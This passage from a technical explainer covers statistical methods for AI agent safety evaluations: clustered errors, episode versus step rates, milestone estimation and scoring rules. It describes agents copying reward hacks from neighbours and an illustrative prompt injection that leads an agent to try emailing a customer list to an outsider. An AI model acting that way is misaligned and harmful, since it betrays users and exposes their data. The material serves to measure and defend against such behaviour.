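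For a general claim about an agent's safety, the second argument is stronger, and the evaluator should cluster by scenario. The first argument still holds as a warning that 0.49 leaves out any bias in the choice of scenarios. The evaluator can publish both errors as long as each is labeled. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) does something similar, giving a rerun standard error for its main score on the fixed benchmark and errors clustered by task for pass rates and costs.

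Clustering by episode, at 0.31 points, fits neither claim. It is about the error the evaluator could have expected from running 200 different scenarios once each. The same number of episodes would then have given a much more precise answer about new scenarios. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* derives this from the variance of an average over n tasks with T runs each:

Var = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

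The first term comes from the variance between tasks and the second from the variance between runs of the same task. If the budget fixes the total number of runs, nT, only the first term can change, and it is smallest when the runs are spread over as many tasks as possible. When the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each.

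Rerunning the same scenario may add almost no new information. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, ran 225 short scenarios 30 times each at temperature 0, and the answers hardly varied. Counting all 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

Scenarios that come in families, such as the sets of four in *AgentBoundary*, should be clustered by family. In general, the clustering unit should be the largest group whose members share a cause that would differ in a new sample.

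When two agents face the same scenarios, the analyst should subtract one agent's score from the other's within each scenario and then calculate the clustered standard error of the differences. Subtracting partly cancels the difficulty that a scenario poses for both agents, so the comparison is usually more precise than the two separate error bars imply. The differences have their own intraclass correlation, which *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses to estimate how much information its repeated runs add.

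### Agents that share a workspace

In some tests, several agents read the same files or messages, so one agent's violation can lead to another's. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that solve programming problems and can cheat to pass a faulty automated test. In one experiment, Vaid placed agents in networks of 256, including one agent in each network that always cheated. Each agent saw the code six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

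Something that neighbours have in common could partly explain that gap. It can't explain all of it, because other experiments by Vaid changed only the record of teammates' work that an agent could read. Adding one cheat marked "accepted" to that record raised the share of GPT-5.6 Luna agents that cheated from 44% to 96%. This is state dependence across agents rather than across steps.

The network experiment produced 9,167 outcomes from 2,292 agents over four rounds, but from only 12 networks. Since a cheat can spread through a whole network, the network is the independent unit. Each network contributed about 760 outcomes, so an intraclass correlation of 0.01 would give a design effect of 8.6. Cheating was more common in networks with random links (34%) than in those where an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of each other (26%). Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect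 this eight-point difference, though it might look reliable to someone counting agents instead of networks. Even the networks may not be fully independent if they work on the same problem. On the second programming problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

### When turns become rows in a table

Dependence also distorts tests of whether two variables are correlated, such as whether an agent's messages grow longer before it breaks a rule. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) measured this distortion in 202 conversations between four German-speaking users and four chat systems. The conversations contain 11,639 turn pairs, each consisting of a user's message and the reply. A language model labelled every pair for three properties, including whether the reply was manipulative, and Schessl calculated 66 metrics from the text.

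Schessl ran 113 tests for an association between a metric and a label. When all turn pairs were pooled and treated as independent observations, 65 associations were significant after a standard correction for multiple testing. Thirty of those 65, or 46.2%, did not pass two further checks.

One check replaces n with an effective sample size for two series:

n_eff = n · (1 − ρ_x ρ_y)/(1 + ρ_x ρ_y)

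Here ρ_x is the correlation between the metric's value at one turn and at the next, and ρ_y is the same for the label. Because the formula uses their product, a persistent metric barely reduces the effective sample size if the label changes at random. In Schessl's worked example, a 200-turn conversation with ρ_x = 0.8 and ρ_y = 0.33 has an effective sample size of about 116, and a correlation of 0.15 goes from significant (p = 0.034) to not significant (p = 0.11).

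A step rate doesn't have this protection because it is the average of a single series. If the series is long and the correlation between steps shrinks geometrically with the distance between them, the effective sample size is n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where n is the number of steps and ρ is the correlation between adjacent steps. With ρ = 0.8, 200 steps estimate the rate about as precisely as 22 independent steps would.

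The other check, a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole conversations, accounted for all 30 failures. The formula alone would have kept all 65 associations, because it allows for persistence from one turn to the next but not for differences between conversations that last from beginning to end. One cumulative metric had a correlation of 0.186 with the manipulation label across the pooled turns, but 0.024 after Schessl subtracted each conversation's own averages.

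For both hypothetical agents from the previous section, the correlation between one step and the next is about 0.19, but their design effects differ. A few of the first agent's episodes are risky throughout, so any two steps of an episode correlate at 0.19, however far apart they are, and the design effect for a 25-step episode is 5.6. The second agent's risk rises only after a violation, so the correlation fades within a few steps and the design effect is about 1.45. If all episodes are independent, 5,000 steps carry about as much information as 890 independent steps for the first agent and 3,400 for the second. A correction based only on the correlation between neighbouring steps would treat the two agents alike, while resampling whole episodes handles both correctly.

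The 46.2% may include real associations, because these can also fail a stricter test. Schessl's simulations measure false positives directly, since they include cases with no association. In those cases, a test at the 5% level should reject the null about 5% of the time. The pooled test did so when at least one series was free of dependence, but rejected up to 70.6% of the time when both were dependent. The formula on its own still rejected up to 52.0% of the time, while the bootstrap's rejection rate stayed between 4.7% and 6.3%.

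It is uncertain how much of this carries over to other data. One of the four users supplied 79.1% of the turn pairs. With a slightly different version of the criterion, the share of failures was 47.8% for the full data and ranged from 43.3% to 67.5% when one user at a time was left out. Handling values at the start of conversations differently lowered the main figure to 36.1%. The judge's input also included its own labels for the preceding five turns, which may have made the labels more persistent.

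Correcting for dependence changed very little on three public collections of conversations between people. The share of failures was 0% on two and 5.3% on the third. Their labels showed almost no persistence or tended to alternate, and each collection had at least a thousand conversations. Counselling dialogues, where two of the three labels did persist, fell in between. Resampling whole recordings instead of single utterances widened their intervals by a median factor of 1.7. Safety labels can be far more persistent than any of these. In *SafetyDrift*, for example, the "violated" state is permanent.

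### Measured correlations in agent benchmarks

Two groups have published intraclass correlations for agents. Both treat complete runs as the observations and group them by task or agent configuration. Their figures show how much information a rerun adds, but not how strongly the steps within a run correlate. Both groups also measured task success, not safety.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* ran each question 64 times. On GAIA, whose questions require tools and several steps of reasoning, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On FRAMES, which requires combining information from several documents, it ranged from 0.496 to 0.735 across eight models.

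On the easiest GAIA level, GPT-4o answered 22.7% correctly over 53 questions with 64 runs each, or 3,392 runs in total. A formula in the paper treats these runs as independent and gives a standard error of 0.7 points. But runs of the same question have a measured correlation of 0.561, so the design effect is 1 + 63 × 0.561, or about 36. The 3,392 runs therefore give about as much information as 93 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 4.3 points. The resulting 95% interval, 14.2% to 31.2%, almost matches the published one of 14.0% to 31.4%. The published interval therefore does account for clustering, although the formula does not.

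The paper rightly treats a high intraclass correlation as a good sign, because it means that an agent performs consistently on each question. But it also means that reruns do little to narrow the error bar, since a rerun that nearly always repeats the last result adds little information.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) used a finer cluster in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*. They varied the model, time limit, instructions and other settings of a coding agent on scientific tasks, and ran each configuration five times per task. Differences between configurations explained 39.4% of the variance in scores over all completed runs, and 46.1% among runs that made a genuine attempt. At 39.4%, five runs of one configuration carry about as much information as two independent observations.

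The intraclass correlation also depended on which runs were counted. On a set of astronomy questions, it fell from 29.4% to 6.9% when Wiedmann and colleagues excluded runs without a genuine attempt. An intraclass correlation describes a particular collection of clusters and runs, so using one from another benchmark could make the estimated design effect wrong by a large factor.

### Too few clusters

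The clustered standard error and the cluster bootstrap both estimate the variation between clusters from the clusters in the sample. With few clusters, or with one that dominates the rest, they tend to produce intervals that are too narrow and significant results too often. Schessl resampled the four users as a rough check, but did not treat the result as evidence about users in general.

Small samples make the usual 95% interval unreliable even without clustering. The factor of 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. When they put the questions in clusters,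 intervals based on Miller's clustered errors also contained the true score less than 95% of the time in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage at every size from 3 to 100 questions. This model is a simple relative of the hierarchical models used for testlets.

Bowyer and colleagues drew the true scores evenly from 0 to 100%, but safety violations are often rare, which makes a moderate number of clusters less informative than it looks. Suppose the 40 scenarios in the running example have the same mix as all scenarios, of which 90% produce no violations in 125 steps, 5% produce ten and 5% produce 15. The true violation rate is then 1% of steps. If many evaluators each drew 40 new scenarios and calculated a 95% interval clustered by scenario, only about 88% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

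Nearly all of the misses would understate the risk, with the whole interval below 1%. An evaluator who happens to draw only one risky scenario gets a low rate and, because the sample varies so little, a small standard error. Using the multiplier meant for 40 clusters, 2.02 instead of 1.96, would not widen any of these low intervals enough to reach 1%. In about 1.5% of tests, the evaluator would draw no risky scenario, and both methods would return a rate and standard error of zero. Evaluators should therefore report the number of clusters that contained a violation as well as the total, which in the running example is four out of 40.

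## From the risk per step to the risk per episode

The error bars in the invented test describe how precisely it measures the 1% step rate. The risk that a 25-step task includes at least one violation depends on both that rate and how many violations fall in the same episode.

### When one violation is enough

The usual way to turn a step rate into an episode rate is the product rule. If every step is safe with probability 1 − p, and the steps are independent, the chance of T safe steps in a row is 1 − p multiplied by itself T times. Therefore:

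P(at least one violation) = 1 − (1 − p)^T

If steps were independent, p = 1% and T = 25 would imply a violation in 22% of episodes, or about 44 of the 200. Only ten episodes (5%) had one. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the upper end of the 95% interval for the observed rate, clustered by scenario, is only about 10%.

Without independence, the risks at the individual steps, p₁ to p_T, determine only a range:

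max p_t ≤ P(at least one violation) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + p_T)

If each of 25 steps has a 1% risk of going wrong, the share of episodes in which at least one step goes wrong is between 1% and 25%, however the steps depend on each other. It is 1% if the same episodes go wrong at every step, and 25% if no episode goes wrong more than once.

The position within the range depends on m, the average number of violations in episodes that have at least one. For episodes of equal length, the relationship is exact:

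episode rate = T × step rate / m

In the running example, m is 5, so the episode rate is 25 × 1% / 5 = 5%. The table compares this with other ways a 1% step rate could arise, including the two hypothetical agents from the section on why steps depend on each other.

| Pattern of violations over 25 steps | Violations per affected episode | Episode rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same episodes go wrong at every step | 25 | 1% |
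| Running example | 5 | 5% |
| First agent (heterogeneity) | 5.0 | 5% |
| Second agent (state dependence) | 1.35 | 18.5% |
| Independent steps | 1.13 | 22% |
| No episode goes wrong twice | 1 | 25% |

The product rule's 22% is near the top of the range. When violations are this rare, the rule can understate the episode rate only slightly but overstate it many times over.

When risk varies between episodes, putting the average risk per step into 1 − (1 − p)^T always overstates the episode rate. The chance of a clean episode, (1 − p)^T, falls steeply at first as p rises and then levels off, so a mix of very safe and very risky episodes has more clean episodes than a uniform set with the same average risk. For the first agent, 95% of episodes carry no risk, so the episode rate cannot exceed 5%, however risky the rest are.

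With state dependence, repeated violations inflate the step rate. If a developer removed the second agent's extra risk after a violation, the step rate would fall from 1% to about 0.8%, but the episode rate would stay at 18.5%, because nothing after the first violation can change whether an episode has one. If one violation instead rules out the next, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a database, dependence moves the episode rate up towards 25% at the same 1% step rate.

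Evaluators also use the product rule to convert an episode rate to a longer or shorter task, and the result can be too high or too low. About 5% of the first agent's 25-step episodes contain a violation. For a 250-step task, the rule predicts 40%, but the true figure is still 5%, because only one episode in twenty carries any risk. A company that tested this agent on 25-step tasks and used the rule to estimate its risk on 5-step tasks would predict 1.0%. The true figure is 3.4%, because violations in the risky episodes tend to occur early.

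### When every stage has to succeed

Some harms require an agent to succeed at several steps. To steal a company's data, an agent might have to break into a server, find a password, use it to reach a second machine and copy the files out unnoticed. Analysts often estimate such risks step by step. For example, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes a prompt for estimating how often a group of attackers with access to a particular language model would succeed at a single step of an attack.

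Suppose that each of four stages succeeds in 10% of attempts. If the stages are independent, all four succeed in 0.1⁴ of attempts, which is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. Without independence, the bounds for k stages are:

max(0, p₁ + … + p_k − (k − 1)) ≤ P(all k stages succeed) ≤ min p_i

Here the chance of completing the attack could be anything from zero to 10%. It is 10% if the same tenth of attempts succeeds at every stage, for example because the agent refuses in the other nine tenths. The product rule would then understate the risk by a factor of 1,000.

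Clustering therefore makes the product rule overstate the risk of at least one violation and understate the risk that an agent completes every stage of an attack. Both errors arise because clustering makes the steps of an episode more likely to turn out alike. Episodes in which every step is safe become more common than the rule predicts, and so do attacks in which every stage succeeds. Assuming independence is not always the cautious choice, because it can hide nearly all of the risk of multi-stage harms.

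For two steps, the size of the error follows directly from their correlation ρ:

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent whose two steps depend on one toss of a fair coin. If both steps succeed only on heads, each succeeds half the time, and an agent that reports 50% confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. The product of the two confidences is 1/4, but the agent completes both steps half the time (ρ = 1 in the formula). If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the confidences are just as well calibrated and their product is still 1/4, but the agent never completes both steps (ρ = −1).

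The same correlation can matter greatly for one kind of harm and hardly at all for the other. In the running example, two steps of an episode each have a 1% risk and a correlation of 0.158. By the formula, the chance that both are violations is 0.17%, about 17 times the 0.01% under independence. The chance that at least one is a violation falls only from 1.99% to 1.83%. Over 25 steps, the overlaps add up, and assuming independence also gives a large error in the chance of at least one violation. However, pairwise correlations no longer determine that chance, so two agents can have identical correlations between every pair of steps and different episode rates.

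For a given average error rate per step, positive correlation between errors makes error-free runs more common. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a framework for measuring reliability on long tasks, notes that a confused agent tends to stay confused, and predicts that performance will deteriorate faster than linearly as tasks get longer. If agents do worse on long tasks than the product rule implies, a more likely reason than correlation is that their error rate rises as they go, as Sinha and colleagues found in the running-sum task.

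### A measured gap

Lin and colleagues compared the product rule with actual results in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores such as putting a clean mug on a desk. An agent based on Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps. A planning program calculated the remaining distance to the goal after each step, and a step counted as correct if it didn't increase that distance.

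Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps gave a 51.0% chance of at least one wrong step in 20, while the actual figure was 37.8%. For 50 steps, the calculation gave 86.1%, while the actual figure was 72.6%.

These gaps came from a weak correlation between the outcome of a step and whether all earlier steps had been correct. Lin and colleagues measured it at 0.079 over all episodes and 0.035 among repeated runs of the same game. The drop suggests that some of the dependence came from differences in difficulty between games. Even weak dependence can produce an error of 13 percentage points over enough steps.

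The correlation within games also varied with the definition of a correct step. It was 0.178 and 0.395 under two stricter definitions. All three definitions concerned mistakes in household tasks, and a safety test may define violations much more narrowly.

Even if the steps are independent, a product of per-step estimates can be wrong because the estimates themselves are biased. Lin and colleagues also had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions and state its confidence in each answer. The product of the stated confidences was far higher than the share of chains with four correct answers. In the one setting where errors were measurably correlated, the model's overconfidence in single answers contributed 0.468 to the discrepancy, while the dependence term was 0.048. A small bias in each step's estimate grows with every multiplication, so an evaluator who multiplies scores from an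 agent or a judge should check the individual scores before their correlation.

### When episodes differ in length

All of this assumed that episodes have the same number of steps. When they don't, the step rate can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose two models each attempt 200 tasks. Model A refuses 100 of them after two steps and works on the other 100 for 30 steps each, committing one violation in each of 50 tasks. Model B works on all 200 tasks for 30 steps each and commits one violation in each of 60.

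| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 200 | 200 |
| Steps | 3,200 | 6,000 |
| Episodes with a violation | 50 | 60 |
| Step rate | 1.56% | 1.0% |
| Episode rate | 25% | 30% |
| Average of the episodes' own step rates | 0.83% | 1.0% |
| Episode rate among tasks not refused | 50% | 30% |

Model A has a higher risk of harm per step but a lower risk per episode. Its refusals prevent harm in half of its tasks but add only 200 safe steps to the count, whereas 100 more full-length episodes would have added 3,000.

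Statisticians call this informative cluster size, which means that the number of observations in a cluster is related to the outcome. The standard example is from dentistry, where people with severe gum disease have often lost teeth, so a study that pools all teeth gives the sickest patients the least weight. One remedy is to calculate a rate for each patient and then average over patients. Another is to draw one tooth at random from each patient and repeat the draw many times, which gives the same answer on average. Averaging the step rates of individual episodes in the same way gives 0.83% for model A and 1.0% for model B, so model A is again safer.

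These rates have different uses. The pooled step rate is the chance that an action drawn at random from the logs is a violation, which could help a company plan how many logged actions its staff should review. A user who hands over a task needs the episode rate. The rate among tasks not refused matters if users learn to word requests so that model A stops refusing. If violations were then as common in the previously refused tasks as in the others, half of model A's episodes would contain a violation, and model A would be the more dangerous model.

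Clustered standard errors don't solve this problem. They would put a suitably wide interval around 1.56%, but a user choosing between the models would still be looking at the wrong quantity. A developer could also lower the step rate without making the agent safer. If model B listed the contents of a folder before every action, its episodes would have 60 steps and its step rate would halve to 0.5%, but 30% of its episodes would still contain violations.

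In real agents, episode length is strongly linked to outcome. In Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, episodes of the easiest task type averaged 16.3 steps and 96.7% succeeded, while episodes of the hardest type averaged 46.1 steps and 13.5% succeeded. The hardest type took longer because failing agents tend to continue until they reach the step limit. Pooling the steps would therefore give an episode of the hardest type nearly three times as much weight, on average, as an episode of the easiest type.

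Episode length can also make a score look informative when it isn't. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested whether the product of an agent's confidence in each step predicts which episodes will fail. With GPT-5.1 on ALFWorld, the product ranked a random successful episode above a random failed one 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the prompting method. When Matsnev replaced the confidences with random numbers, the figure was 92% to 94%. A score of one divided by the number of steps did better, at 96% to 99%. Every extra factor below 1 lowers a product, so the original score mostly measured length. The effect was weaker on a shopping benchmark and small on a set of simulated websites.

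### Counting opportunities

A test can count the occasions on which an agent could break a rule, instead of counting steps. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots in simulated kitchens and on simulated tabletops. Its unit is the triggered event, which brings a safety rule into force. For example, gripping an object triggers a rule that the robot must hold it steadily until it lets go. Adding harmless movements to an episode doesn't add triggers, so it doesn't lower the violation rate.

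In the kitchen simulator, violations per trigger rose about 2.5-fold, from about 0.03 on the simplest tasks to about 0.075 on the longest. The share of episodes with at least one violation rose fivefold, from 12% to 60%. The robots were less reliable at each trigger on the longer tasks, which also had more triggers. However, the share of an episode that the robot spent in violation per trigger went down. The long tasks differ from the short ones in ways other than length, so the comparison can't show that length alone made the robots less reliable.

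Clustering also varied by type of violation. For most types, an episode with a violation had exactly one, but collisions and other unsafe contacts averaged 3.1 to 4.5 per affected episode, depending on the model. This average is m in the conversion formula, so dividing the expected number of these contacts per episode by m would give the share of episodes with at least one.

Despite these differences, Huang and colleagues found that violations per trigger and the episode rate ranked the models identically in both simulators. A reversal like the one between models A and B is therefore not inevitable. It may be less likely for robot-control models than for language agents, which can end a task early by refusing.

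Counting triggers also has a weakness, because the robot's behavior affects the count. A robot that stalls early triggers few rules and looks safe because it had few chances to break them. One that keeps dropping and regripping an object triggers the same rule repeatedly. Huang and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of a task's safety rules that an episode triggers.

### Testing a long task in stages

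Multiplication does work under any dependence if each factor is the right one. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of passing k milestones M₁ to M_k in order is:

P(all) = P(M₁) · P(M₂ | M₁) · … · P(M_k | M₁, …, M_{k−1})

Each factor is the success rate among attempts that have already passed all the earlier milestones. Under full dependence, the same tenth of attempts succeeds at all four stages, so the factors are 10%, 100%, 100% and 100%, and their product is the correct 10%. The earlier calculation was wrong because it used each stage's overall success rate instead. For single steps, the corresponding factors depend on the hazard, which can change during an episode.

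Few attempts at the whole task reach the later stages. If a task has four milestones, each with a 10% success rate, an evaluator needs 10,000 attempts on average to see one success. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) proposed the milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* to reduce the number of attempts needed. For each milestone, the evaluator prepares a state in which the agent appears to have passed the earlier ones and starts a few runs from there. Multiplying the milestones' success rates gives an estimate for the whole task.

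*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the original results, for a task called "Implement paper" that had four milestones. Phuong and colleagues ran each model ten times from the start of each milestone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra failed every run. From this, Phuong and colleagues derived an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that a model would complete the task in one attempt. With the same kind of calculation, forty failed attempts at the complete task would support a bound of only about 1 in 12, so nearly all of the reassurance came from multiplying probabilities across the milestones.

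#### A test of the method

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) checked the method on ten tasks easy enough for agents to complete sometimes. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, and most of the tasks came from GAIA. The researchers ran each task from start to finish 100 times for comparison, and ran each milestone separately 100 times.

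The method worked well when a complete run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in the prescribed order. The measured success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on one task out of ten. When only the final answer counted, the rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the method's estimates were consistently too low because agents were reaching the right answer while skipping or reordering milestones. In a crossword, for example, an agent can fill in the words in almost any order.

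Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which favor the method, so they expect larger errors on realistic work such as debugging a large codebase. In a safety test, underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, because the evaluator concludes that an agent is less capable of causing harm than it is. However, the method made the estimates less variable, as their mathematical analysis predicted, and it may still be a good choice for an attack with only one possible order of steps.

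#### Prepared states and reached states

Højmark and colleagues started each stage from states that the agent had reached in its own successful runs, as the chain rule requires. Their test therefore largely did not examine the effect of starting from solutions written by people, as Phuong and colleagues did. An agent may do better from a human-written solution because it is tidier than the agent's own work, or worse because the agent doesn't understand it.

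Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the missing premise the transport assumption. Their version requires the success rates measured from prepared states to be at least as high as those from any state the agent reaches in deployment, whatever its history. They point out that runs from prepared states can't test this.

The method fails when the stages share a hidden cause. Suppose an agent decides at the start of each run whether to cooperate, and does so 10% of the time. In deployment, it decides once and then either refuses or completes all four stages, so the true chance of completing them is 10%. The method instead tests each stage in separate runs from a prepared state. The agent makes a new decision in each run, which removes the dependence between stages. Each stage then has a 10% success rate, and multiplying the four rates gives 0.01%.

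Resources that carry over cause a similar problem. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) assumes that an agent's future success depends on which milestone it has reached, not on how it got there. The paper acknowledges that this is only approximately true when a task has inventory limits or time constraints. In a safety test with a 25-step limit, an agent that takes 20 steps to reach the third milestone has five left, while one that starts there from a prepared state may have all 25.

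The problem disappears when each point in the task has only one correct state. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs. With a fixed strategy, the position before each move is known in advance as long as all earlier moves were correct. Researchers can therefore test a random sample of moves from the positions a faultless run would reach. The error rate per move stayed stable as the number of disks grew. Few safety scenarios are this predictable, because an agent can reach the same password through many different conversations and searches.

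Complete runs can be used to check the method if the evaluator records which runs reached each stage. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) recorded this for agents working on security tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash at first seemed poor at reusing information it had obtained earlier in a task, but the checkpoints showed that it had mostly failed to reach the point where it had anything to reuse. Dividing late successes by all runs would have made an early weakness look like a late one. If enough runs reach a stage, the evaluator can compare their success rate from there with the rate from prepared states. A clear difference would mean that the prepared states are a poor substitute for those reached in complete runs.

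## Ways of scoring a whole episode

So far, the episode rate has meant the share of episodes with at least one violation. Evaluators also use other rules to reduce an episode to one score, and the same episode can pass under one rule and fail under another.

### Five rules for one episode

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize customer complaints for a manager, and the agent takes ten steps. At step 3 it opens a complaint containing hidden instructions to send the customer list to an outside address (a prompt injection attack). At step 4 it creates a public link to the list. At step 5 it tries to email the link to the outside address, but the mail server rejects the message. At step 6 it deletes the link before anyone opens it. In the last four steps it writes the summary and sends it to the manager. The test rates severity from 0 to 3, with 2 for exposing personal data and 3 for trying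 to hand it to an outsider.

| Rule | Quantity it estimates | Score for this episode |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation | Chance that an episode contains at least one violation | Unsafe |
| Unsafe end state | Chance that an episode leaves the environment in a forbidden state | Safe |
| Worst severity | Distribution of the worst violation in each episode | 2 out of 3 |
| Share of unsafe steps | Average fraction of an episode's steps that are violations | 10% |
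| Harm completed | Chance that an episode causes the harm the test is about, here a data leak | Safe |

If a stranger had opened the link before step 6, the harm would have been done, even though the end state would still have been safe.

These scores leave out the rejected email. With attempts included, the share of unsafe steps would be 20% and the worst severity would be 3. *AgentDoG* (2026), a set of models that judge agent trajectories, uses the any-violation rule, so one unsafe step makes the whole trajectory unsafe. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses the same rule but counts only actions the agent carried out, not ones it only proposed or ones a safeguard blocked. This is the right choice for measuring how much harm an agent does with its safeguards in place. An evaluator who wants to know how the agent would behave with weaker safeguards should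 count attempts too.

The definition of completed harm also varies. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tests a defence against prompt injection and counts an attack as successful if it diverts the agent from the user's task, even if the attacker's goal is never met. By that definition, the attack on the complaints agent succeeded. The defence reduced successful attacks to zero, so the rate must also be zero under a narrower definition that requires the attacker's goal to be met. If the rate were above zero, the narrower rate could not be worked out from it alone.

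End-state rules are practical because an agent can often do a job properly in several ways. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) score 507 business tasks mainly by checking the final contents of the databases. Their checks accept any valid route to the right result and also catch side effects, such as a change to the wrong customer's record.

However, an end-state rule misses violations that leave no trace in the final state. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, created 300 faulty runs of a simulated customer-support desk, each by inserting one fault into a correct run. In one type of fault, the agent refunds the right amount without first checking whether the customer is eligible. In 175 of the 300 runs, the case still ended with the correct refund or referral, so a check of the outcome alone would have passed them. That proportion depends on which faults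 Mohammadi chose to insert and does not show how often real agents make them. Skipping the eligibility check is harmless only when the customer happens to be eligible, so a rule that ignores the omission could miss a risk to later customers.

Unlike the any-violation rule, the worst-severity rule distinguishes a trivial slip from a disaster. Averaging the scores assumes that the difference between severity 1 and 2 matters as much as the difference between 2 and 3. Evaluators can avoid that assumption by reporting the share of episodes that reach each level.

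### Which episodes to count

The rate also depends on which episodes are in the denominator. Suppose three agents are each given 100 legitimate tasks, and every task offers a shortcut that breaks a rule. One agent is capable, one often breaks down because of technical errors, and one refuses many tasks at the start.

| | Capable agent | Error-prone agent | Refusing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused at the start | 0 | 0 | 60 |
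| Broke down before the shortcut | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Reached the shortcut | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Took the shortcut (violation) | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Finished the task | 90 | 24 | 40 |
| Finished, but with a violation | 18 | 6 | 8 |
| Unsafe share of all episodes | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| Unsafe share of episodes that reached the shortcut | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Unsafe share of finished episodes | 20% | 25% | 20% |
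| Finished safely, as a share of all episodes | 72% | 18% | 32% |

The capable agent looks the most dangerous when the rate is calculated over all episodes. This rate is the right one for someone who wants to know how often the current agents will break a rule on tasks like these. But the error-prone agent is safer only because it seldom gets far enough to misbehave. If its developer fixed the technical errors and it still took the shortcut 30% of the time, its rate over all episodes would rise from 12% to 30%. The refusing agent's rate could rise to 20% if users found wordings it does not refuse.

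Counting only episodes that reached the risky choice removes this false appearance of safety, but it can make comparisons between agents unfair. The error-prone agent may reach the shortcut only in easy tasks, where the temptation may be weaker or stronger than in hard ones. Counting only finished episodes also misses harm done in tasks the agent never completes, which includes half of the error-prone agent's violations. An evaluator can run a harmless version of each task to find out which ones an agent can finish, then calculate the safety rate over those same tasks, whatever happens in the risky version.

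*SafeHarness* states that its unsafe rate excludes failed runs. A judge model labels each run failed, safe, partially unsafe or fully unsafe. In one configuration, where a second agent criticizes the first one's actions, the defence lowered the unsafe rate from 45.0% to 26.3%. It also lowered the share of tasks with a meaningful response from 86.5% to 77.9%. If the tasks without one were the failed runs, the unsafe share of all runs fell from about 38.9% to 20.5%. On that assumption, the drop is 18 or 19 percentage points with either denominator, but including failed runs makes each rate about six points lower.

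*SafeHarness* also reports the share of attacked tasks that the agent completed safely, which rose from 48.1% to 59.4%. This is strong evidence that the defence did not work merely by stopping the agent from responding, because an agent that never responds would score zero on this measure.

Refusing is sometimes the correct response. *SafeHarness* takes its tasks from a benchmark of 2,000, and 1,265 of those have no safe way to do what the user asks. The judge is told which tasks these are so it can distinguish a correct refusal from excessive caution. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains agents to use tools safely, makes a similar distinction. Its judge penalizes refusals of harmless tasks and expects the agent to refuse harmful ones immediately, without carrying out any part of them.

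A "safe" label can also hide whether the agent faced any danger. *AgentDoG* labels a trajectory safe both when the agent resists a prompt injection and when there was none to resist. *DriftNet* (2026), which presents a prompt-injection detector, criticizes merging these cases. Resisting 50 attacks is much stronger evidence of safety than completing 50 tasks that contained none.

Evaluators also have to choose how to score episodes with unresolved judgements. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* excludes these episodes from the denominator unless evaluators found a violation elsewhere in the episode. Suppose 10 of 100 episodes have a confirmed violation, 70 are clean and 20 are unresolved. This rule gives 10/80, or 12.5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of unresolved episodes.

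### Success once and success every time

When evaluators run each scenario several times, they can report how consistent the agent is as well as its average score. Two common measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, credits pass@k to work on code generation by Chen and colleagues (2021). *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because a company needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time.

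If a scenario has n runs and c of them succeed, the estimates are:

pass@k = average over scenarios of [1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)]

pass^k = average over scenarios of [C(c, k)/C(n, k)]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The ratio in the second formula is the share of those choices in which every run succeeded.

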